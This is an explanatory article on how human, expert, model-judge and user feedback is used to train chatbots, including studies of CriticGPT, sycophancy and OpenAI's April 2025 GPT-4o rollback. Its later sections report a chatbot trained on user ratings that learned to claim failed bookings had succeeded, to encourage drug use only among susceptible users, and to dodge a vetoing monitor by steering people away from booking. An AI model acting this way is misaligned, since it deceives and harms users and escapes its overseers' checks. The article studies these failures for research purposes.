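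CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who spent about 50 minutes on each critique. For code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported more bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from its comments and deleted the bad ones found about as many problems as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false reports.

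OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of which was not code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, reviewers who read its critique substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT flagged, so the two figures are not quite comparable. If CriticGPT flagged half of all the answers and the rest were fine, the overall rate would be 12%, still twice the 6% found without critiques.

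McAleese and colleagues did not train a chatbot on the improved ratings. They warn that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own, which might do more harm in training than the scattered mistakes it removes.

Later studies found that the benefit depends on what the assistant shows. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested a fact-checking model at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. The model was right about 87.7% of them, and a majority vote of paid raters was right about 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Using the raters' votes for those sentences and the model's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

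The researchers then gave raters different kinds of help with the difficult sentences. Search results and quotations from web pages raised the accuracy of individual raters from 71.3% to 79.3% where the model's verdict was right, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong. Adding the model's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the model was right, but made raters clearly less accurate than unaided raters where it was wrong.

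With quotations, the combined accuracy of raters and model reached 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, unaided raters and the model together reached 90.3%. By then the quotations no longer helped, and raters were less accurate when they saw the model's full output than when they had no help.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues extended this work to eight datasets, with tasks such as spotting deceptive answers and unsafe plans by AI agents. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters. Groups of three unaided raters were right on 62.5% of the items and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%, but they often failed on different items. Out of 1,000 items, Sonnet was wrong on 347, and the unaided groups were right on about 127 of those.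 When other raters chose from three answers that Sonnet suggested, each with a short explanation, they were right on only about 71 of the 347.

Overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7%, because the raters with suggestions also followed Sonnet more often when it was right. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss the loss, which affects the cases where human judgment adds something to the model's. On the dataset of deceptive answers, when Sonnet's preferred suggestion was wrong but another of the three was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. They weren't shown which suggestion Sonnet preferred. Shi and colleagues compared the groups but didn't establish that the suggestions caused the difference.

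These results may be mixed because raters can check a quotation or a comment on a line of code, but can simply copy a finished answer. The tasks differ too much to be sure.

Experts can also notice a model's mistake without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked a model judge's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings only slightly more often when the judge was wrong (21%) than when it was right (17%), so much of what they noticed did not affect the final labels.

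Checking existing work went better in *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), where professional translators revised error marks made by themselves, by colleagues or by automatic systems. The revised marks were better, and revising automatic ones took no more human work than marking from scratch. The translators did this kind of work regularly, and both automatic systems were reasonably good, so the result may not hold for novices or worse systems.

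### Crowd workers and professionals

An early comparison of crowd workers with professionals comes from machine translation. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators reassess entries from a 2020 translation competition. The translators marked every error in a segment, up to five. The penalty was one point for most minor errors and five for major ones.

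In the competition, crowd workers ranked a human translation from Chinese into English last of nine entries. When the ranking was based on errors marked by professionals, it came second of ten, behind only another human translation. The crowd workers compared the entries with a reference translation instead of the Chinese original, which could explain some of the difference. But Freitag and colleagues also had crowd workers and professionals rate the translations on the same seven-point scale, with the original beside them. The same human translation ranked seventh in the crowd workers' ratings and second in the professionals', so the choice of raters mattered even when the method was the same.

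Most automatic measures of translation quality agreed with the professionals' ranking better than the competition's human scores did. This comparison assumes the professionals' marks were right, so it can't test them. But it is more likely that the crowd missed errors than that nearly every machine system in 2020 translated better than a person.

In October 2026, *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* reported a similar gap. Annotators in the translation competition had marked an average of 0.65 errors per segment. Better-qualified annotators using the same procedure marked 3.34, and a third group using a new procedure marked 4.66. The paper concludes that the choice of annotators may matter even more than the method.

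The competition's annotators also spent less time on each segment, a median of 34 seconds compared with 2.46 minutes for the better-qualified annotators. They marked roughly 1.1 errors per minute and the better-qualified annotators 1.4, so time accounts for most of the gap in errors marked per segment. The better-qualified annotators may have known more, or they may mainly have been willing to read carefully.

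Crowd workers can do as well as an expert on other tasks. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) asked six proficient German speakers whether TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. An expert who couldn't see their labels agreed with the majority on 88.3% of 120 comments, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. The study, which used only one expert, shows that a crowd can recognize hostility in a short comment. It didn't test whether a crowd can find errors in a chatbot's long answer.

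Cohen's kappa measures how much two people agree beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It averaged 0.47 between pairs of crowd workers and 0.65 between the expert and individual workers, and was 0.73 between the expert and the workers' majority vote. Voting helps when most people are usually right. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 90% of the time. On the reading questions in Wen and colleagues' study, voting would have lowered accuracy.

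The wording of the task also helped the crowd. In a pilot that asked one general question, agreement was only 0.175 on a related measure. Hakimi and colleagues then split the question in two, asking first whether the comment was about immigrants or immigration and then whether it portrayed these groups negatively. Raters no longer had to work out the intended standard themselves.

### When experts disagree

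Experts can see errors that others miss and still judge them by different standards. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, January 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health, scoring each answer from 1 to 5 on eight criteria. They had first spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practicing together.

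The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters or noise. The ICC ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and values below 0.40 usually count as poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised it to between 0.223 and 0.556.

Raters agreed least on "boundaries", meaning how clearly an answer explained a chatbot's limits. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, was −0.203 on this criterion. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the level of chance, and a negative value means that raters agreed less than they would by chance.

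Alpha can be negative even when raters don't rank the answers in opposite orders. Suppose one rater gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2. Their ratings of any answer always differ by two points, but two ratings drawn at random from the whole set differ only about half the time, so alpha is close to −1. Similarly, one psychiatrist here gave a 2 to 92% of the answers, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague had given a 4.

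Interviews showed why the psychiatrists' scores differed. The stricter of two psychiatrists gave a high score only if the answer reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, while the other was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. More generally, one psychiatrist put avoiding harm first, another asked whether the answer would encourage someone to seek help, and the third stressed cultural context. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists held different but reasonable clinical views. They think making the three agree on one score would only force some of them to give up a defensible position.

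That conclusion is less convincing for boundaries than for the other criteria. A developer could separate the factual question from the policy question, as the hate-speech researchers did. All three psychiatrists could probably agree on whether an answer says that it comes from an AI. The developer has to decide whether every answer must say so, perhaps after hearing the psychiatrists' reasons. Qualities such as empathy are harder to divide this way.

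The psychiatrists' scores were also closer together than the low ICC suggests. On answers about suicidal thoughts, each score was on average 0.60 points from the mean of the three, compared with 0.46 for answers about attention deficit disorder. For scores of 4, 4 and 5, the average distance would be 0.44. An ICC can be low because raters disagree strongly or because the answers are so similar that even small disagreements lower it. Still, disagreement was among the highest on suicide, which is worrying because a bad answer there could do the most damage.

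If the psychiatrists differed only in strictness, having them compare pairs of answers instead of rating each one would solve the problem. The researchers did not test this. A rater who gives nearly every answer a 2 may also have no clear preference between two of them.

A single expert's judgment can also change over time. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, May 2026) studied nine specialists in language technology and IT who had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. When experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one point. These percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so the number of repeated scores may have been very small.

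The researchers also tried to make an 8-billion-parameter language model reproduce each expert's scores. They gave it the expert's professional background and, in some versions, the criteria the expert claimed to use. Adding the criteria made the predictions less accurate for seven of the nine experts. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely on knowledge they can't put into words. The experts may also have described reasons they hadn't used, since they wrote down their criteria after scoring the proposals.

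The failure was probably due in part to a weak model. Its scores for innovativeness exactly matched the experts' only 4% of the time, which is worse than random guessing even on a ten-point scale, so it must have erred systematically, for example by scoring far too generously. The experiment is better evidence that written criteria can be incomplete than that no model could learn an expert's judgment.

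### Is disagreement noise or information?

Developers who treat disagreement as noise assume that each item has one correct label, which every rater sees imperfectly. They average the ratings or take a majority vote, and collect more judgments if the result is still uncertain. This protects the reward model from careless mistakes. Jafari and colleagues cite simulations in which even small amounts of random noise made reward models much worse.

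They argue that disagreement between experts can be informative. If one psychiatrist gives an answer a 4 and another gives it a 2, the average is a 3, a score neither would defend. Averaging is therefore a policy decision, even if it looks like routine statistics. They recommend that experts state their clinical approach before they start, that developers keep the ratings separate, and that a system behave more cautiously on topics where experts disagree.

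Xu and colleagues go further and argue that developers should preserve legitimate disagreement for its own sake, even where it doesn't improve a model's performance. They want developers to recruit raters as a careful pollster would, by defining the population the model will serve and setting quotas for different groups. They also want datasets to include each rater's judgments. HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, at first included only average scores, and its makers later added the individual ones.

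The two sides disagree mainly about whether a correct label exists independently of the people judging. This can vary from question to question, and asking raters the same question twice helps to find out. Suppose 70% of raters say that an answer needs a disclaimer. If every rater is equally uncertain and says yes with a probability of 70% each time, a rater gives the same verdict twice in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases. If 70% of raters firmly want a disclaimer and 30% firmly don't, nearly everyone repeats their verdict. Raters hold lasting, opposing opinions only in the second case, even though the split is the same in both.

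The psychiatrists rated each answer only once, so their study can't separate the two in general, although 92% of the scores had the same value, which is far too regular to be random. The scores that changed after three months look more like the result of noise, or of experts reconsidering.

Repeating a question doesn't reveal errors that a person makes every time. A developer can look for those by showing raters what someone else noticed. A rater who overlooked the salt in a recipe will probably change their verdict, but a vegan who objects to cheese won't. If the crowd workers in the translation competition simply missed errors, developers shouldn't preserve their verdicts as a different perspective. Xu and colleagues accept that telling errors from real differences is still difficult in practice.

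A chatbot also has to respond even when its raters disagree. Xu and colleagues compare this with a court, which issues one binding ruling by majority but publishes the dissenting opinions. A developer could likewise choose one policy on disclaimers and record who disagreed and why, so that others can see the choice and challenge it later.

### Users and model judges

When the target is a user's own satisfaction, no expert can overrule the user. Users can still miss factual errors, and the reading model trained on Arena votes became better at getting people to accept wrong answers. Many users also struggle to say what they dislike. Model judges are cheap to run, don't tire, and can give feedback in any format, but they have to infer what the user wants.

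Language models give feedback well when people have spelled out the standard. Hakimi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 the same two questions about TikTok comments that they had asked crowd workers. It labeled about 25,000 comments for $28, while 3,800 human labels cost $316. Small classifiers trained on the larger set of GPT-5.2 labels matched the human majority on test comments better than classifiers trained on the human labels. This advantage depended on asking the two questions separately. People still wrote the questions and supplied the final test labels.

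Satisfaction with a personalized answer is much harder to specify. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes reports on scientific literature for a particular researcher. It infers a profile of the researcher from papers they choose, proposes ways to adapt the report, and then writes it. In tests with simulated users and model judges, the system did better than its competitors on most measures.

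The researchers then interviewed 21 computer scientists for 90 minutes each while they used the system with their own papers and questions. The scientists were satisfied with 73% of its output. Their complaints about the rest included nine common kinds of error that the earlier tests had not measured. For example, a profile might treat a detail of one paper as a general interest, or a proposed change might narrow the report too much.

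Balepur and colleagues tested whether four model judges could have predicted these complaints by showing them outputs that users had liked or disliked. The judges received the same material as the users, plus a definition of the possible fault and six examples. For every disliked output, the test included two that the same user had liked, so a judge that always answered "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. None of the four did significantly better.

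A judge can fail this test and still be somewhat useful. Suppose the user disliked a third of the outputs, and the judge flags half of those and a quarter of the liked ones. For every three outputs, it is right about 0.5 + 2 × 0.75 = 2 of them, the same two-thirds as a judge that flags nothing. But the user disliked half of the outputs it flags, compared with a third of all outputs. The result therefore shows that these judges can't replace users, but their flags could still carry some information about what users want.

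Adding more examples to the prompt made little difference, though the researchers note that other prompts, or a reward model trained on more data, might do better. They tested one system with a small group of computer scientists, and complaints from people in other fields may be easier to predict. A judge like the one in the example could still save users some effort by choosing the outputs most worth asking them about.

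## Training on the reactions of users

Without being asked, people who get a bad recipe from a chatbot often press thumbs-down, rephrase the question, or point out that dried spaghetti takes ten minutes to cook, not one. These reactions cost the developer almost nothing, and they come from the people the chatbot is meant to satisfy. But users react because they want a better answer, and nobody has given them instructions or a standard to apply.

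*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts written reactions into five kinds. The table applies this scheme to the spaghetti recipe.

| Kind of reaction | Example |
|---|---|
| Praise | "Great, thanks!" |
| Rephrased request | "How do I cook spaghetti so that it's soft?" |
| Complaint without a correction | "That can't be right." |
| Complaint with a correction | "It needs ten minutes." |
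| Request for missing information | "How much salt?" |

### How often users react

Most conversations contain no written reaction, because the user leaves after the first answer. WildChat is a public collection of one million conversations that people had with ChatGPT in exchange for free access, and 148,715 of them went beyond one question and answer. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to search these longer conversations for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine signs of dissatisfaction, such as a request for a revision. About 19,000 contained at least one sign, which is 12.8% of the longer conversations but only 1.9% of the whole collection. In the longer conversations, 4.4% of messages expressed dissatisfaction and 1.3% expressed satisfaction.

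On 50 conversations that people had also labeled, GPT-4 caught 48% of the dissatisfied messages, and 83% of its flags were correct. If these rates hold for all the longer conversations, the true share of dissatisfied messages is about 4.4% × 0.83 / 0.48 = 7.6%.

Liu and colleagues got a far higher figure by reading conversations themselves. They labeled the user's second message as feedback in 30 of 34 WildChat conversations. They counted any message that implied the first answer fell short, such as a request to label an axis on a plot. Much of the gap probably comes from this broader definition. It can be unclear whether a message implies a shortcoming. For example, a user who asks which wine goes with a pasta recipe may think the answer should have mentioned one, or may only just have thought of wine.

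Unhappy users are also more likely to give feedback. Shi and colleagues found dissatisfaction in about two and a half times as many conversations as satisfaction, and they warn that their data underrepresents satisfied users. As in the robot experiment, a person's silence doesn't show whether they were satisfied.

### Turning a complaint into a training pair

A complaint identifies a bad answer, but DPO also needs a better one. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 summarize what each dissatisfied user wanted, such as short, direct answers, and then write a new answer with this summary in its instructions. Because some users had wanted explicit or harmful material, the instructions also required the new answer to be safe. Shi and colleagues used the new answer as the preferred one in the pair and the answer that had provoked the complaint as the rejected one.

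This produced 20,281 pairs. In a second version of the data, the model being trained wrote both answers, one with the summary and one without, and GPT-4 filtered out pairs in which the preferred answer did not fit the user's wishes.

The researchers trained three small models on each version. For comparison, they trained the same models on questions from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, with GPT-4 choosing the better answers and no users involved. The table shows win rates, corrected for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a version of GPT-4 judges the answers.

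| Model | Before training | User complaints, GPT-4's answers | No users, GPT-4's answers | User complaints, own answers | No users, own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 24.3% | 34.9% | 32.5% | 29.0% | 27.2% |
| LLaMA 3 | 22.9% | 34.2% | 32.2% | 30.1% | 28.8% |
| Qwen 2 | 28.7% | 39.4% | 40.6% | 42.6% | 38.3% |

Training on complaints did better in five of the six comparisons, by 1.3 to 4.3 points. But training without users produced most of the same improvement, so much of it must come from GPT-4's help. The two datasets also contain different questions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the complaints from the effect of using real users' questions, which might be better training material even without the complaints.

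Shi and colleagues also tested the models on 540 conversations from users whose data they had kept out of training. Without information about what the users wanted, GPT-4 preferred the LLaMA 3 model trained on complaints 45.5% of the time and the one trained without user feedback 38.8% of the time. With a checklist of the users' wishes, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on complaints 50.8% of the time.

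### Useful signal or noise?

A developer who rewarded every answer that users praised would also reward some answers that go along with inappropriate requests. Liu and colleagues measured the toxicity of requests in WildChat and in LMSYS, a collection of conversations from a website where people compare models. In both, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than requests chosen at random. Users tended to praise the model when it went along with an inappropriate request, and some LMSYS users praised it to encourage it to carry out a harmful task.

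The researchers therefore concentrated on complaints. They had a stronger model answer the original request twice, once from the request alone and once with the first answer and the user's complaint as well. A reward model rated the answer informed by the complaint higher only 19% of the time. When the reward model was also given the complaint, this rose to 48%, which is still no advantage. Training on what users had complained about helped on the short questions in the MT-Bench benchmark, but not on the longer, more complex ones in another benchmark, WildBench.

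This comparison puts complaints at a disadvantage. The informed version was given a weak answer and may have copied some of its faults. And a reward model that isn't given a user's request for a vegan dish has no basis for scoring a recipe without cheese higher.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues made a fairer comparison by having models revise the same answer with and without seeing the user's complaint. They used 1,000 real complaints, after filtering out those that expressed only one user's taste. A larger model dealt with the problem in 89% of cases when it saw the complaint and in 70% when it didn't. For a smaller model, the figures were 53% and 26%. The experiment shows that complaints help a model revise an answer, but it involved no training, so it didn't test whether they help as much there.

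A stronger model then judged each pair of revisions without seeing the complaint. For the larger model, there were 215 cases in which only the informed revision dealt with the problem, and the judge preferred that revision in 34% of them. For the smaller model, there were 274 such cases, and the judge preferred the informed revision in 54%. In the remaining cases, the judge called a tie or preferred the revision that did not deal with the problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that complaints are useful and that model judges are biased against the answers that complaints produce, which would explain the earlier negative result.

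The weak point is that another call to a model judge decided whether a revision had dealt with the problem, and its verdicts agreed poorly with human annotations of 63 of the revisions (Cohen's kappa was 0.24). This judge did see the complaint, so it could have accepted an answer that visibly responded to the complaint without fixing anything. In such cases, the second judge may have been right to prefer the other answer. The improvement from 70% to 89% is uncertain for the same reason.

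The evidence is firmer for faults that the researchers planted. Verdicts on whether a revision had fixed the fault agreed well with human annotations (kappa = 0.81). Yet when the other revision had left the fault in, the judge preferred the larger model's repaired answer only 54.6% of the time. It could detect these faults, since it preferred the original answer to the faulty one at least 96% of the time when the fault was the only difference. It seems to have missed the fault more often once both answers had been rewritten. Revisions made without feedback contained a larger share of changes to style, which may have interfered with its judgment.

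Model judges probably undervalue what users point out, though nobody can tell by how much from the real conversations. A developer who uses a model judge to choose which complaints to train on may discard the ones that contain information new to the model.

### Choosing which reactions to learn from

One reaction can contain several requests that should change the model in different ways. Suppose a user replies to the spaghetti recipe that the pasta needs ten minutes, that the sauce should be vegan, and that they would also like a poem about Naples. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to separate these requests and check whether every good answer to the original request would have met each one. Every good recipe gives the right cooking time, so that part should change the model's default behavior. A vegan sauce is one good option among several,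 so the model should offer it only where it fits. The poem is unrelated to the recipe, so the model learns nothing from it.

To change the default behavior, the method runs the original model twice over the old answer, once with the correction in view and once without. It then trains a copy that never sees the correction:

loss = KL(copy ‖ original with correction) + λ · KL(copy ‖ original without correction)

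The first term teaches the copy to behave as if it had read the correction. The second is a regulariser that keeps it from changing anything else. Suppose the original model, on reaching the cooking time, gives "ten" a probability of 20% and "one" 80%, and the correction changes these to 90% and 10%. The loss is then lowest when the copy gives "ten" a probability of 60% if λ is 1, or 81% if λ is 0.25.

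A second copy handles optional wishes. It reads the request and the first copy's answer, then either leaves the answer alone or suggests a change. Li and colleagues trained the system on 15,000 reactions from real conversations, using a model with 14 billion parameters. Its score on following explicit instructions rose from 65.9% to 69.7%, and its win rate on open-ended questions from 63.8% to 66.4%. On new requests from real users, it gained only 1.1 points, and its score on a test of knowledge barely changed.

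Sending corrections and optional wishes through the same copy gave 67.6% and 64.6%, so keeping them apart accounts for a good part of the improvement. Teaching the second copy when to leave an answer alone mattered even more. Without examples of such answers, the score for following instructions fell to 57.6%, well below where the model had started.

Of the parts of these real reactions, 18% counted as corrections, 44% were optional wishes, and 38% contained nothing to learn from. Li and colleagues also had a model judge whether reactions were relevant, specific and possible to act on. About half of the real reactions met all the criteria, compared with 97% of those from simulated users on another benchmark. Methods that work well with simulated users may therefore do worse with real ones.

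### Thanks for a failed attempt

A sincere reaction can also mislead. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small models shop for simulated users in an online store. A separate model read each user's reaction and judged whether the attempt had succeeded. Every night, Kongsilp trained the small models on the day's apparent successes.

One version of this reader scored polite disappointment as approval. In one case the shopping model had bought nothing, and the user thanked it warmly for trying and left. The reader gave this the top score, so the shopping model trained on this failed attempt. Three of five runs collapsed after the first night and never recovered, and their models bought almost nothing.

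Kongsilp then had the reader first check whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, the share of polite complaints and give-ups that it misread as success fell from 15.8% to 1.0%. This test overstates the improvement, because the new version's instructions included an example almost identical to the reaction that had caused the problem. Still, after two weeks, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 out of 100, close to the 63 scored by models that learned from the true outcome.

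By day 60 those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22. Few of their lessons were failures, but they had only about two a day, compared with around twenty for the models that learned from the true outcome. The shortage of lessons may explain the decline, but Kongsilp didn't test whether a model with two correct lessons a day would also have declined.

Reading reactions more carefully did not help when users couldn't see the result. In a second set of experiments, the models worked in customer service, changing bookings and orders in a database that customers couldn't access. Customers often thanked the model after it had failed, because they believed it had done what they asked. The reader interpreted these reactions correctly, but 80% of the conversations it chose for training were failures.

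The larger model then went from completing 23% of test tasks to 4%. However, learning only from true successes also lowered its score, to 13%, perhaps because most of those successes came from one kind of task. The damage from misplaced thanks is clearest on airline bookings, which both groups of models had practiced. Models that learned from true successes ended at 35% on these tasks, compared with 2% for those that learned from thanks.

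### Satisfaction without success

*GAUGE* used the same customer-service benchmark to compare satisfaction with success directly. Conversations that satisfied a human panel had failed about as often as the others. Across the 150 transcripts, the correlation between satisfaction and success was −0.15, with a rough 95% confidence interval of −0.30 to +0.01. The data are therefore compatible with no relationship or a weak negative one, but not with satisfaction being a useful sign of success.

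Asking a different question about the conversation would not have helped. The panel also rated how respectful, clear and helpful the agent seemed and whether they would come back, and none of these ratings tracked success either. More evidence did help. In a set of conversations where 40% had failed, 33% of those accepted by a model judge that saw only the conversation were failures. For a judge that could also read the customer's goal and the agent's actions in the database, the figure was 20%.

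The gap between satisfaction and success probably depends on how easily people can check the result. A person who asks for a shorter email can see at once whether it is shorter. Simulated customers could not look into the database, and students who need a tutor often cannot tell when an answer is wrong. In mathematics tutoring, where people rated their satisfaction and graders checked the answers, 38.7% of the highly rated conversations had ended in a wrong answer.

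### Advice that people like

When people ask for personal advice, there may be no database to check the answer against, and an answer can please them while doing harm. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the user had deceived someone or broken the law.

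In three experiments with 2,405 participants, Cheng and colleagues found that a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. In experiments where participants discussed real conflicts of their own, the conversation also made them more certain that they were right and more eager to keep using the chatbot. People trusted and preferred the sycophantic models.

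Agreement from the chatbot raised both participants' confidence and their approval of the chatbot. The added confidence wasn't always bad, since some participants may well have been right, but a thumbs-up doesn't show whether it was justified. More time to check the answer might have helped the raters whom a trained model misled about facts, but it might not change the verdict here. Training a chatbot on such approval rewards it for agreeing more.

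### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with ChatGPT, which a very large number of people were using. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

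The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and brought in more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes to the reward that are harmless on their own can together favor flattery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main reward gives an honest answer 1 point and a flattering one 0.6, while users give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 1. If one change adds half of the users' score to the total, the honest answer still scores higher, 1.25 to 1.1. If a second change adds the same amount again, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.6 to 1.5.

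| Answer | Main reward only | With one change | With both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

Either change on its own leaves the honest answer ahead. With both, training favors flattery.

OpenAI had tested the update before release, and most of the results looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their behavior with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. But these tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and usage, so they rewarded much the same thing as the new training signal. OpenAI did not test specifically for sycophancy before release.

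Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. The company chose to trust the favorable numbers over their impressions, which it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday, April 27, it had enough evidence of a problem to change the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This is the best-known case of training on user approval going wrong, but it is limited evidence about the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI did not report the effect of each change separately, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

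### Singling out susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took an ordinary safety-trained chatbot with 8 billion parameters and trained it through repeated rounds of KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and reacted badly when the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had worked, or to talk users out of the trip. In another setting, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and gave a thumbs-up if the chatbot encouraged them. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds.

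Most real people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so the researchers made only 2% of the simulated users susceptible to such encouragement. Their profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage drug use among those users while still giving everyone else sensible advice. It also learned this when the profiles didn't mention gullibility, as long as something in them distinguished the two groups.

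To illustrate the incentive, suppose susceptible users approve of 30% of sensible answers and 90% of encouraging ones, while other users approve of 70% of sensible answers and 20% of encouraging ones.

| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 20% = 21.4% |
| Sensible with everyone | 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 70% = 69.2% |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 70% = 70.4% |

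The targeting policy scores highest, so training moves towards it. It raises average approval by only 1.2 points, and a developer who noticed the change would see it as a small improvement. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model did no worse than the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, because nothing in those benchmarks identifies a user as susceptible.

This study shows that a model could learn to give harmful advice even if very few users reward it, provided the model can recognize those users. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations has plenty of information to identify them. Training on the judgments of paid annotators is safer in this respect, because the model usually has no information about the individual who will judge its answer. The study doesn't show how many real people would reward harmful advice, because its users were language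 models that the researchers had told how to react.

### Possible remedies

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety training into every round. Even when this made up three quarters of the data, it did little to reduce the model's harmful behavior towards people describing a temptation. It did improve the model's scores on the safety benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those scores could wrongly conclude that the remedy had worked.

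The second was a veto: GPT-4o-mini read the conversations before each round of training and removed those it judged harmful, whatever the user thought of them. This often helped, but none of the four versions the researchers tried worked best in every setting. In the booking experiment, the veto stopped the chatbot from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to steer people away from booking, which the vetoing model was less likely to detect. In conversations about drugs and other temptations, the vetoing model could recognize most of the harmful answers, but the chatbot still learned harmful behavior from the borderline cases that got through.

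Human experts might veto more reliably than GPT-4o-mini did, but they can't read every conversation. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI proposed using them later, when deciding whether to release a model. It promised that behavior problems could block a release even when A/B tests looked good, and that it would give more weight to testers' impressions. It reported no test of the new procedure. The testers' unease about GPT-4o was justified, but we can't tell from one case how often such a veto would stop a good update.

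Another option is to score approval and answer quality separately, so that a developer can see when one rises at the expense of the other. Li and colleagues' experiment successfully separated two kinds of request, but both kinds came from the user. For tasks with a checkable result, the second score can come from the result itself. In Kongsilp's store, a model that learned from true outcomes kept nearly all of its gains for a simulated year, though this was a single run. Personal advice has no such check, so the second score would have to come from other people's judgment. The GPT-4o update shows that a second score isn't enough if the developer lets approval outweigh it.

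Waiting before asking for a rating would help when the result becomes visible later. The user who thanked a chatbot for a booking that didn't exist would probably take back the thumbs-up after discovering the mistake at the airport. Kongsilp suggests going further and learning from what people do afterwards, such as returning a purchase or canceling a booking, because people don't do these things out of politeness. The study didn't test this idea, and such signals arrive late and have their own biases. A delay would also help less with advice about a quarrel, because someone convinced by a chatbot that the other person was entirely to blame may still be grateful a month later.
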